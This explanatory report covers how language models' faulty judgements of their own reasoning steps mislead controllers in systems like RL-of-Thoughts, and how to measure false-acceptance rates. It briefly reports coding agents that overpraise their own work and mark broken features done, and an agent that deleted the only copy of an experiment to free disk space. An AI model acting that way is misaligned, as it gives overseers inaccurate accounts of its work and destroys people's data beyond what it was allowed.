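# How self-evaluation errors in language-model reasoning lead to wrong controller decisions and wrong answers

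## Reasoning systems that choose their next move from the model's own verdict

Some AI systems solve a problem in written steps and prompt the language model that wrote each step to judge whether it is correct. The system uses this verdict to decide whether to continue, repair the step, try another route, or stop and answer. This design is cheap to build because it needs no second model or human marker, and it often raises accuracy. Its weakness is that the model has to find its own mistakes. When the model judges a faulty step to be correct, the system chooses its next move based on that error, which can carry through to the final answer.

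### What a written step does to the steps after it

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a large enough model, given a few worked examples, writes out "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" before it answers. The technique has been standard since. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

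A step is one unit of the model's written reasoning that a reader could judge by itself, such as an equation or a deduction. The generator is the language model in its role of writing steps. It works from the prefix, which is the problem plus the steps accepted so far. If $x$ is the problem and $z_1, \dots, z_i$ are the accepted steps, the generator samples the next step from $p(z_{i+1} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_i)$. Nothing in that expression marks any accepted step as doubtful, so a wrong step enters it in the same way as a right one.

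*RL of Thoughts* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from GSM8K. Mark has ten yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones than yellow, and a quarter as many green ones as yellow and purple together. The correct answer is 18 purple, 7 green and 35 in all. Suppose the generator instead calculates the number of purple flowers as 10 × 0.8 = 8. Then yellow and purple come to 18, green comes to 4.5, and the total is 22.5. The arithmetic after the wrong step is all correct. Here the half flower suggests a mistake, but most wrong steps leave no such clue.

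An early error can make new errors more likely, in addition to passing a wrong value to later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words with integer values and asked them to look up a word each turn and add its value to a running total. They then altered the history so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so inherited errors did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in models with over 200 billion parameters.

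Not all models show this effect. Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which reinforcement learning has trained to work at length before answering, held steady even when the whole history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because those models drop their earlier working between turns, unlike a system that feeds all its accepted reasoning back in. *Pigeonholing* (2026) also found large differences between models. It correlated each model's accuracy on each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the context. After two wrong turns, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem from a clean start was a poor guide to its accuracy after the mistakes.

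### Why designers add a controller

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a model left to keep writing often fails to catch its own early error, because the later steps stay consistent with the error and reinforce it, and nothing in the system forces the model to go back. Their survey separates reasoning, which proposes the next step, from control, which decides whether to commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain. Hao and colleagues are motivated by a more practical problem. Fixed recipes apply the same pattern to every problem, although some problems need to be split into parts and others just need the next line.

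The controller is the component that steers reasoning by choosing the next move. It can be a hand-written rule, a small neural network, or another language model. This meaning differs from "control" in AI safety, which often refers to restraining a possibly dangerous system.

Designs differ in what information the controller receives. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), it receives the problem and all the reasoning text and actions so far. Many other controllers receive a summary, called the state signal. In *CoT2-Meta* (2026), this is a fixed-size record that includes a score for the reasoning process, a confidence value and the history of repairs. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the controller keeps a plain-language note, rewritten every cycle, which might record that one lemma is still unverified. The systems of most concern here build the state signal from self-evaluation, which is a model's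 judgement of a step it wrote.

### Once round the loop in RL-of-Thoughts

RL-of-Thoughts (RLoT), a system by Hao and colleagues, is a good example because it has few parts and the paper includes the prompts. One cycle works as follows.

1. The generator writes a step from the current prefix.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, evaluates that step.
3. The system collects the scores into a state signal of seven numbers.
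4. The controller, which the paper calls the navigator, maps those numbers to one of five actions.
5. The generator carries out the action, the system adds the resulting text to the prefix, and the cycle returns to evaluation.

On the very first pass there is no step yet, so the model evaluates the bare problem. The evaluation prompt asks about seven aspects:

| Aspect | What the model has to decide about the current step |
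|---|---|
| A1, modelling | Does it follow correctly from the original problem? |
| A2, clarity | Is it clear enough to support further reasoning? |
| A3, calculation | Is the numerical computation right? |
| B1, complexity | Does the final answer still need complex reasoning or calculation? |
| B2, alternatives | Are there several ways to go on from here? |
| C1, closeness | Is it close enough to reach the final answer directly? |
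| C2, completeness | Does the problem or an earlier step supply everything this step needs? |

For each aspect the model gives 1 for False, 2 for Unsure or 3 for True, and 0 if the step does not involve that aspect. It also has to write a reason for each score, but the reasons never reach the controller. (The paper is inconsistent about the scale. Its main text gives 1 to 3 and an appendix calls the judgement binary, so anyone auditing a copy should look at the code.)

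Only A1 and A3 directly assess whether the step is correct. The other five concern clarity, difficulty and progress. The model is also prompted to score only the current step, so no later evaluation is meant to revisit a faulty step that has passed.

The controller can then choose among these actions:

- **Reason one step.** The generator writes one more step.
- **Decompose.** It splits the task into subtasks, works through them in order and summarises the results. Only the summary goes into the prefix.
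- **Debate.** It drafts three plans, compares them, picks the most promising and takes one step along it. Only that step goes into the prefix.
- **Refine.** It reviews and revises the current step without reasoning further.
- **Terminate.** It gives the final answer in the required format.

A few hard-coded rules limit the choice of action. If the first action is "refine", the system replaces it with "reason one step". Once an answer has appeared, the system can only "terminate", and after five actions it terminates even if the work is unfinished. It runs the whole procedure three times per problem and takes the majority answer, or a random one if all three differ. Voting helps when the runs make different mistakes. Cai and colleagues point out that extra sampling can leave a shared systematic error uncorrected, and a mistake that the model makes and approves in most runs will win the vote.

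The controller is a three-layer network with only 2,566 parameters. Hao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning over 3,000 episodes. For the main experiments, they used the 1,736 of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had failed when asked directly. The reward came from a process reward model, which rated the reasoning after every action. Such a model is trained to score intermediate steps, not just final answers. The language model's parameters never changed. The process reward model is not used after training, so at run time the only judgement of correctness is the language model's judgement of itself.

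The results were good for the small models of the time. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 66.0% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 57.1% for direct answers and 60.8% for the best competing method in the main comparison. The largest gain over a competing method was 13.4 percentage points, with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What the controller cannot know

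The navigator receives only seven scores, not the text. Each score has four possible values, so there are $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible state signals, and the navigator chooses the same action for all prefixes that share a signal. Training can at most find the action that works best on average across those prefixes.

In the Mark's garden example, Hao and colleagues inserted the incorrect line 10 × 0.8 = 8. The model scored the modelling False and the calculation True, which supports choosing "refine". If the model had scored both True, and the other five aspects as it would for the correct line, the controller would have received the same scores as for the correct line, which gives 18 purple flowers. The controller has no other input that could reveal the error. Hao and colleagues report a failure of this type among their cases.

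The system may still correct a mistake that the scores miss, but not because the controller has detected it. The generator reads the whole prefix when it carries out an action, so it may correct the mistake while doing something else. A trained controller can also learn to call for repairs even when the scores look fine; "reason one step" followed by "refine" was among the most common two-action patterns on MATH and GPQA.

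Hao and colleagues tested whether a controller does better when it reads the reasoning text, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three benchmarks. A language model that chose actions from the raw reasoning averaged 67.2%, and a version fine-tuned for the job averaged 64.2%, while the small network working from scores reached 72.2%. At least with a model of that size and the training they gave it, the small network did better than both alternatives even though it doesn't see the text.

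### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A step is either correct or faulty, and the model either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | The step is correct | The step is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The model judges it correct** | Correct acceptance | **False acceptance** |
| **The model judges it faulty** | **False rejection** | Correct rejection |

A false acceptance leaves an error in the prefix and gives the controller no reason to repair it. A false rejection makes the controller revise or abandon sound work, which wastes computation, and the revision sometimes breaks a correct step. The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty steps that the model judges correct. If a batch of solutions contains 40 faulty steps and the model accepts 10 of them, the rate is 25%, regardless of how many correct steps the solutions contain.

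To place RLoT's scores in the table, one has to decide whether "Unsure" counts as a rejection. One also has to decide how to classify a 0, because a calculation score of 0 ("not involved") for a step with a wrong sum hides the error about as well as a 3 would.

### Other designs that depend on a self-evaluation

**Tree search.** In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 developed several partial solutions at once and rated each one. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it rated every candidate as sure, maybe or impossible, and the search kept the best five at each level. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for a plain chain of thought. GPT-4 rated a partial solution's prospects more than its correctness. Wrongly accepting one does less harm than in RLoT because the search keeps up to four other candidates.

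In the same paper's crossword experiment, the search dropped a branch whenever the model judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. Some of these rejections were wrong. GPT-4, for example, took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search found correct solutions to three games that it had otherwise failed to solve within its 100-step limit. But its overall results got worse, so pruning helped on balance despite the model's errors.

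**Verify and revise.** *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies this loop to whole proofs. A model writes a proof and improves it, then acts as its own verifier (whatever judges a step or answer), lists the faults in a bug report, and uses the report to revise the proof. The system accepts a proof only after it has passed five checks. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran the published code, reports that an attempt ends after ten failed checks in a row or after 30 rounds.

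The repeated checks guard against false acceptance. An optional review of the bug report guards against false rejection, which Huang and Yang call a "false negative", though papers differ on which error they mean by that term. The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models. Huang and Yang's impression from long use is that the verifier seldom misses a critical error, but they give no counts.

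**Agents that mark their own subtasks complete.** In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes coding agents that build one feature at a time from a specification and evaluate their own work before handing it to a separate tester. The company reports that agents tend to praise their own work. In a setup without the tester, the agent moves on once it judges a feature done, and if that judgment is wrong, it builds the next part on top of a broken feature.

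Systems for research mathematics have a similar problem with lemmas instead of features. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two such systems, Danus and Ansatz, which accept intermediate claims based on a language model's review instead of a formal proof check. Danus uses an independent verifier, so this is not strictly self-evaluation. But its parallel workers share one graph of accepted facts, so if a false claim enters the graph, any of them can use it as a premise.

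## One failure traced from a wrong equation to a wrong action

Hao and colleagues describe two failed runs of RLoT, in which a language model scores its own latest step and a small network uses the scores to pick the next action. In one run, the model approved a wrong equation, so the network acted on false information. This failure calls for better self-evaluation. In the other, the model's scores were right but the network still chose a harmful action, which calls for a better controller.

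### The wrong equation

The problem asks which values of $p$, $q$ and $r$ make $x^9+px^6+qx^3+r$ exactly divisible by the cubic $x^3-3x^2+4x-1$. One way to solve it is to reduce the high powers of $x$. Wherever the cubic equals zero, $x^3 = 3x^2-4x+1$. Multiplying by $x$ gives $x^4 = 3x^3-4x^2+x$, and substituting for $x^3$ again gives $x^4 = 5x^2-11x+3$. Repeating this takes every power down to a quadratic:

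$$
\begin{aligned}
x^5 &= 4x^2-17x+5\\
x^6 &= -5x^2-11x+4\\
x^7 &= -26x^2+24x-5\\
x^8 &= -54x^2+99x-26\\
x^9 &= -63x^2+190x-54
\end{aligned}
$$

Putting the expressions for $x^3$, $x^6$ and $x^9$ into the large polynomial leaves the remainder on division by the cubic:

$$(3q-5p-63)\,x^2 + (190-11p-4q)\,x + (4p+q+r-54)$$

The cubic is a factor only if all three brackets are zero. The first gives $3q = 5p+63$ and the second gives $4q = 190-11p$. Together they give $p=6$ and $q=31$, and the last bracket then gives $r=-1$.

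The model wrote $3q = 24p-36$. Any correct relation between $p$ and $q$ must hold at $p=6$, $q=31$, but there the left side is 93 and the right side is 108, so the equation is wrong. It looks plausible because it has whole-number coefficients and simplifies neatly to $q = 8p-12$. Combining it with the correct equation $4q = 190-11p$ would give $p = 238/43$, which is suspicious for a problem of this kind, but that clue comes only later.

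When the model evaluated this step, it falsely accepted the modelling, scoring it True. The controller then chose "debate", but Hao and colleagues say "refine" was needed.

"Debate" was a poor choice here because the prompts forbid calculation while the model drafts and compares its plans, and none of them tells it to recheck $3q = 24p-36$. That equation stays in the prefix, and the next self-evaluation covers only the new step.

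"Refine" might have failed too. Under its prompt, the model must check the current thought without "further reasoning or calculation", and this error is hard to find without redoing the algebra. Only a rerun with the right action could show whether it would have led to the correct answer.

### The correct result that a refinement spoiled

In the other run, the model correctly found that a sum of cosines beginning with $\cos(2\pi/7)$ equals $-1/2$. The three-term sum $S = \cos(2\pi/7)+\cos(4\pi/7)+\cos(6\pi/7)$ has this value because the seven complex seventh roots of 1 add up to zero. Their real parts are 1 and two copies of each cosine in $S$, so $1+2S=0$.

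The model scored the step True. The controller still selected "refine", and the model replaced the correct result with a false identity, which ruined the solution. Hao and colleagues call this an output error of the navigator and the polynomial failure an input error. This report uses the terms **action error** and **state error**, respectively.

The controller's decision in the cosine run is less clearly a mistake. The controller received only the scores, not the cosines, and refining a step that looks fine may help on average. When Hao and colleagues removed "refine" and trained a new controller, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over three benchmarks fell from 66.8% to 63.3%. A policy that refines often will spoil some correct steps but can still be the best one available for those scores, so one spoiled step is weak evidence that the controller needs retraining.

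Controllers with fixed rules have a similar problem. *Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor, AgentGuard, that warns a web-shopping agent when its actions seem to make no progress. In one task, the warning got the agent out of a search loop. In another, the agent validly selected product options, but AgentGuard issued a warning because the page had not changed. The agent then left the page and lost its selections.

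The generator also contributed to the failure in the cosine run, since the needless instruction would have done no harm if the model had left the step unchanged. A failure can start in the generator even when the information it receives is correct. *BenchTrace* (2026) uses the term "feedback blindness" for cases where an agent ignores an explicit warning and goes ahead with the wrong action.

### A test that separates state errors from action errors

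Reading the log of a failed run suggests a cause but doesn't establish it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that most affected the outcome. Asking a language model to find the responsible step also works badly. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this on hand-annotated agent logs. It matched the annotators' choice 6% of the time, and 24% after the researchers numbered the steps and added the annotators' guidance to the prompt. Some of the disagreement came from the annotations. The researchers reviewed 29 of the cases and found 14 in which the "correct" step was itself uncertain, often because the agent had made several attempts, each with its own mistake.

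The alternative is to change one thing and rerun the system. This approach is older than language-model agents. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had people simulate fixes to individual components of an image-captioning system and measured how much the whole system improved.

For each cycle of a system like RLoT, the log must contain the prefix, the scores, the chosen action, any hard-coded override and the resulting text.

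1. **Find the first faulty step** by checking the run against a worked solution. In the polynomial run this is $3q = 24p-36$.
2. **Compare the scores with the truth.** If they were accurate, as in the cosine run, there is no state error to correct. Skip to step 5 and try a different action by hand.
3. **Correct the state signal and leave the prefix alone.** For the polynomial, change the modelling score from 3 (True) to 1 (False). An algebra slip could also count as a calculation error, so it is worth trying that score too.
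4. **Run the controller on the corrected signal** and record its action. RLoT's network picks the action with the highest estimated value, so one run is enough. A controller that is itself a language model may need several.
5. **Continue from the same prefix to a final answer**, many times with the original action and many times with the new one. If the controller did not choose "refine" in step 4, force it in a further set of runs.

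The runs with the original action are the control group. RLoT samples text at temperature 1.0, so its wording varies between runs, and a failed run may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. For this reason, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) resamples a decision from the unchanged model and compares distributions of outcomes, with confidence intervals. Here, the share of control runs that reach the right answer estimates the prefix's recoverability, which is the probability of still reaching the right answer from that point.

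A few reruns are not enough to rule out luck. Ma and colleagues ran each intervention three times and counted their hypothesis as validated if at least two runs succeeded. An unchanged system that succeeds from that prefix 30% of the time would pass this test about 22% of the time. Twenty or thirty runs in each group are practical for short maths problems and would usually be enough to detect a large effect.

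The final answer also needs a reliable check. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests repairs to GSM8K solutions by executing them, but for web-browsing tasks it relies on a language model's estimate of the outcome. An audit of self-evaluation should avoid such estimates where it can, because they may have the same weakness the audit is meant to detect.

### How to read the result

| What the reruns show | Likely explanation |
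|---|---|
| The corrected signal changes the action, and more runs succeed than in the control group | A state error: the false acceptance contributed to the failure |
| The corrected signal changes the action, but no more runs succeed | The acceptance was false, but the new action did not repair the step, or another error remains |
| The action stays the same, but forcing "refine" helps | The controller responds badly to a correct signal, so fixing the self-evaluation alone won't help |
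| The action stays the same, and forcing "refine" does not help | The generator can't repair this step with the present prompt, or another error remains |
| The original signal was accurate, and a different action helps | An action error, as Hao and colleagues diagnose in the cosine run |
| Most control runs succeed | The system usually recovers from this prefix, and the original run was unlucky |

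RLoT's controller depends on the scores it receives. When Hao and colleagues replaced them with random values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on three benchmarks fell from 72.2% to 61.1%, below the 63.9% it achieved by answering directly. But changing one score may not change the action in a particular run.

If the action changes but the answers don't improve, the auditor should next check whether the model carried out the new action properly. Ma and colleagues classed 58% of their trials on one set of difficult tasks as inconclusive, often because the agent had not followed the corrected instruction. In one case, they told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool to do that. For the polynomial, the auditor should check whether "refine" changed $3q = 24p-36$.

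Another useful test is to replace the faulty equation with $3q = 5p+63$ and continue from there. If the answer is still wrong, the original equation was not the only obstacle. *InT* (2026) made this kind of comparison on 334 problems that were almost beyond the model. In at least one attempt, the model solved 29 problems when it continued from its original faulty step, 31 when it wrote a new step in its place, and 80 when it was given a correction proposed by a 4-billion-parameter model. So a controller that only deletes a bad step and tries again may gain very little.

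Runs with several errors are harder to interpret because redrawing an early, harmless step also redraws everything after it, which can make that step seem responsible for a later mistake. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step where redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Some failures require two errors. If "refine" would have repaired the polynomial, the failure required both a wrong equation and a false acceptance. Correcting either would have prevented the failure, so each looks fully responsible when tested alone. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial example with two jointly responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, respectively. An engineer can often skip this calculation and ask which of the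 two errors is easier to prevent.

### When a false acceptance does no harm

"Debate" could have rescued the polynomial run by choosing a plan that never used the wrong equation. There is a good one. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the roots of the cubic, then $a^3$, $b^3$ and $c^3$ are the roots of $y^3+py^2+qy+r$. The cubic's coefficients give $a+b+c=3$, $ab+bc+ca=4$ and $abc=1$, so

$$p = -(a^3+b^3+c^3) = -(3^3 - 3\cdot3\cdot4 + 3\cdot1) = 6$$

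Similar formulas give $q=31$ and $r=-1$. The system would have answered correctly with the wrong equation still in its prefix. The majority vote can also hide a false acceptance when one run goes wrong and the other two reach the right answer.

An auditor who examines only wrong final answers will miss all these cases and overestimate how often a false acceptance leads to a wrong answer. The sample should include successful runs and the individual runs behind each vote.

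How often a system recovers from a mistake depends heavily on what happens next. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs by AI agents. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. In software engineering they succeeded 72% of the time, even though they had not noticed the mistake themselves in 76% of cases, because failing tests and error messages exposed it. In computer-use tasks they usually noticed the mistake but succeeded only 19% of the time. Not noticing a mistake is only roughly equivalent to a false acceptance, which involves an explicit verdict, but the difference between the two kinds of task shows how much outside feedback can compensate for poor self-evaluation.

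A correct final result can hide errors or damage in the steps that led to it. A proof with a false line is faulty even if its conclusion is true. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, then completed its task.

### The same error under other controllers

In RLoT, a false acceptance leads to the wrong kind of reasoning step. Other controllers use the verdict differently, so the failure looks different in the log. SelfCheck, which Hao and colleagues compared with RLoT, uses a model's checks of its own solutions to weight a vote among those solutions. The agent in *ReflexGrad* (2025) makes a new plan only after five low progress scores in a row, so a single falsely high score could delay replanning.

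This can mislead an auditor who sorts failures by their symptoms. A controller that stops too early may be responding reasonably to a false acceptance, but *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, lists premature termination as a control-flow failure, separate from reasoning failures. The end of the log may not reveal the error either, since Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

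| Controller | What a false acceptance makes it do | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Keep a dead branch, possibly in place of a good one | A highly rated branch whose continuations all fail |
| Verify-and-revise loop | Stop early and return a faulty solution | A final approval with an error still in the text |
| Weighted vote, as in SelfCheck | Give a wrong solution too much weight | A correct candidate that lost the vote |
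| Replanning after low scores, as in *ReflexGrad* | Continue with a failing plan | An isolated high score among low ones |
| Agent with a list of subtasks | Move on from an unfinished subtask | A later failure caused by work already marked complete |

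## Measuring how often faulty steps are accepted

To measure how often a model accepts faulty steps, evaluators have to take a sample of steps, identify the faulty ones, and count how many of those the model approved. Tracing a single failure does not show how common such failures are. Published evaluations sometimes report only accuracy, which can be high even when the model approves every faulty step.

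### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 steps are faulty. A verifier that always answers "correct" is right about the other 900, so it is 90% accurate, but its false-acceptance rate is 100%. Its answers can't help a controller find faulty steps because they are the same for every step. A more useful verifier that catches 80 of the faulty steps and wrongly rejects 80 of the correct ones is also 90% accurate, but its false-acceptance rate is 20% and its false-rejection rate (the share of correct steps it rejects) is about 9%.

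The main published check of RLoT's self-evaluation doesn't show how often it accepts faulty steps. Hao and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of intermediate reasoning at random, checked the model's assessments by hand, and found 82 accurate (95% interval about 73% to 88%). They don't report how many of the 100 steps were faulty or break down the 18 wrong assessments by type. If 20 steps were faulty, the model could have accepted 18 of them, or 90%, or it could have accepted none and wrongly rejected 18 sound steps. The check did use steps that the system produced in normal use, which few of the other figures in this section do.

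Two common summary scores account for the imbalance between correct and faulty steps. Balanced accuracy, $B$, is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of faulty steps rejected. Balanced F1, $F$, is the harmonic mean of the same two shares, which falls sharply if either share is low. A verifier that always answers "correct" scores 50% on $B$ and 0% on $F$.

When a paper reports only these summaries, a reader can still recover the two shares, which are

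$$B \pm \sqrt{B(B-F)}$$

For example, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on steps from olympiad-level mathematics. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2% for $B$ and 24.7% for $F$, which gives shares of 98% and 14%. The formula doesn't determine which share is for correct steps and which is for faulty ones, but Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step correct. So GPT-4.1 presumably rejected 14% of the faulty steps and accepted the other 86%.

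### The measurement in order

1. **Freeze the steps.** Run the whole system on representative problems and save every step, together with the prefix the model had when it judged that step. If each test used newly sampled steps, nobody could tell a change in the judging from a change in the steps.
2. **Label them independently.** People or a program decide whether each step is correct, without seeing the model's verdict.
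3. **Ask for verdicts exactly as the deployed system does**, with the same model version, prompt, context, temperature and amount of thinking.
4. **Report false acceptance and false rejection separately**, with the counts behind them. Decide in advance how to treat "Unsure" and unreadable replies.

The number of faulty steps limits the precision of the false-acceptance rate. If 10% of steps are faulty, a sample of 100 steps contains about ten faulty ones. Accepting three of the ten gives a rate of 30%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 60%. Accepting 30 of 100 faulty steps narrows the interval to between 22% and 40%, but finding 100 faulty steps means labelling about 1,000 steps. These intervals assume that steps are independent, but steps from the same solution usually aren't. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by resampling whole solutions to calculate its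 intervals.

Labelling takes the most effort. For Hard2Verify, annotators with mathematical training graded 1,860 steps using the official solutions, and reviewers checked the labels three times. This took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. For *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three people marked the first error in each solution to a science or logic problem. When they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of the solutions, including those where no majority emerged. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable, but probably also removes some of the hardest cases, which a deployed system would still have to judge.

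When most steps are correct, a few wrong labels can distort the result. In the 1,000-step example, suppose the verifier accepts 20 of the 100 faulty steps, a false-acceptance rate of 20%. If the labellers mistakenly mark 18 (2%) of the 900 correct steps as faulty, and the verifier rightly accepts those, the measured rate rises to 38 out of 118, or 32%. Error rates in real label sets can be much higher. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used for training, cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on reasoning steps, are wrong. Having a second person recheck every apparent false acceptance helps catch such errors, and rechecking a random sample of the other steps too keeps the corrections from all favouring the model.

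Verdicts also vary between runs. Wang and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B three times with the same prompt on the Hard2Verify solutions, and it caught 44.5%, 41.9% and 33.5% of the faulty steps. If the deployed system uses a single verdict, the right figure is the average rate across several such runs, because a majority vote would measure a different system.

### Choices that change the result

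**Natural or planted errors.** Planting errors is cheap, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. Hao and colleagues tried this with three versions of one step in the Mark's garden problem:

| Step for the number of purple flowers | Modelling score | Calculation score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 18 (correct) | True | True |
| 10 × 0.8 = 8 | False | True |
| 10 × (1 + 0.8) = 17 | True | False |

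The model got all six scores right, so it can distinguish a wrong set-up from a wrong sum. But only two of the steps are faulty, and a model that accepts half of all such errors would still catch both a quarter of the time. The errors are also easy ones that a person chose. Pandit and colleagues raise a similar objection to PRMBench, a benchmark whose makers used a language model to insert errors into correct solutions. They argue that inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make. Planted errors are good for a quick test after someone edits the prompt, but the reported rate should come from errors that models make while solving problems.

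**First error or all errors.** ProcessBench, a widely used benchmark, has 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. Open-weight models wrote the solutions, and human experts marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one (*Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026). PRMBench requires a verifier to find all the wrong steps, not just the first (*GPRM*, 2026).

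The difference matters for steps that inherit an earlier error. In the Mark's garden problem, the addition in 10 + 8 = 18 is correct, but the 8 is wrong because of an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues label such a step faulty. RLoT prompts the model to score only the current step, so the prompt may require the model to accept this one. An auditor who applied Pandit and colleagues' rule to RLoT would therefore count many false acceptances that the model was never instructed to avoid. For most controllers, it is more useful to measure how often the first error is accepted, since catching it prevents the inherited ones.

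A verifier can fail to identify the first error by accepting it or by rejecting a correct step before it, so first-error scores don't directly measure how often faulty steps are accepted. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), GPT-5 classified 86.6% of steps correctly on 100 synthetic solutions but identified the first error only 57.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. On faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 with its thinking mode off rejected a correct step before the first error 41.7% of the time and accepted the first error 18.1% of the time.

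GPT-5.5's false-acceptance rate is 31%, as it accepted 18.1 out of every 58.3 first errors that it reached. This rate excludes cases where the model stopped too early, because it then gave no verdict on the real error. The 18.1% raw miss rate and the combined 59.8% both count those cases in the total. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a similar false-acceptance rate of 32%, although its raw miss rate is clearly higher, at 24.4%.

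A model can judge a step in the conversation where it wrote it, or in a new one that contains only the problem and the reasoning so far. The main measurement should use the same type of context as the deployed system. Judging the same frozen steps in both contexts takes little compute and shows whether the context makes a difference.

Error rates for single steps differ from those for whole answers. If an answer counts as faulty whenever any of its steps is faulty, a verifier can miss three of four faulty steps and still reject the answer because of the fourth. False acceptance is therefore often lower for whole answers than for steps. False rejection is higher for whole answers because each correct step is another chance to reject wrongly. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, will reject about 40% of correct ten-step answers. The step-level rates are relevant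 to RLoT, which acts on each step, and the whole-answer rates are relevant to a loop that approves finished proofs.

### GPT-4 judging its own plans

*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports an early measurement of how well a model judges its own work. It used Blocksworld, a planning task in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks using a few permitted moves. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then, under a second prompt, judged whether the plan was valid. If it rejected the plan, it explained why and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. A conventional program called VAL determined whether the plans were actually valid.

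Over 100 problems, GPT-4's verdict on the final plan was right 61 times. The two error rates were very different:

| | Valid final plans (55) | Invalid final plans (45) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 accepted** | 54 | 38 |
| **GPT-4 rejected** | 1 | 7 |

That is a false-acceptance rate of 84% and a false-rejection rate of 2%. Of the 92 plans that GPT-4 approved, 41% were invalid.

Valmeekam and colleagues' 84% covers only the last plan of each run. A run ended as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so the table leaves out most of the invalid plans that GPT-4 correctly rejected. The average run took 3.48 rounds, so GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans across the 100 runs and rejected about 256. If nearly all of those rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 accepted only about 38 out of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. The true rate per verdict lies between 13% and 84%, and the published counts are not detailed enough to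 narrow that range.

The rate per verdict measures how well GPT-4 judged plans, while the final counts measure the results of the whole loop. In 38 of the 100 runs, the loop ended with an invalid plan that GPT-4 had approved. A loop that continues until it gets an approval gives invalid plans many chances to pass. An audit should therefore save every step that the model judges, including the ones it rejects.

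### Models judging other models' work

Most measurements use text produced by another model or a program, so that every model can be tested on the same labelled set. They show how well a model finds errors in general, but not how often it accepts its own faulty steps, where the same weakness may both cause an error and keep the model from noticing it.

BIG-Bench Mistake, an early collection of this kind from 2023, marks the first mistake in step-by-step answers written by Google's PaLM 2. GPT-4, the best model tested, located it correctly only about half the time.

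*FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used half-finished puzzles, which a program can label perfectly. A model had to decide whether a position could still lead to a solution. This is closer to judging recoverability than to judging the correctness of a step, since a position can be unsolvable even if it breaks no rule yet. The table below shows the results on Sudoku, with equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable positions. The last column is derived from the published accuracy and recall.

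| Model | Accuracy | Unsolvable positions accepted | Solvable positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 93.6% | about 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 69.2% | 12.8% | about 49% |
| o1 | 81.0% | 26.8% | about 11% |

In Sudoku, GPT-4o called almost every position solvable. Gemini accepted fewer unsolvable positions than o1 did, but only by also rejecting about half of the solvable ones. In the Game of 24, which takes far fewer moves than Sudoku, GPT-4o accepted only 4.4% of the unsolvable positions. A model's false-acceptance rate varies by task, so a rate measured on easy problems can't be used to estimate the rate on hard ones.

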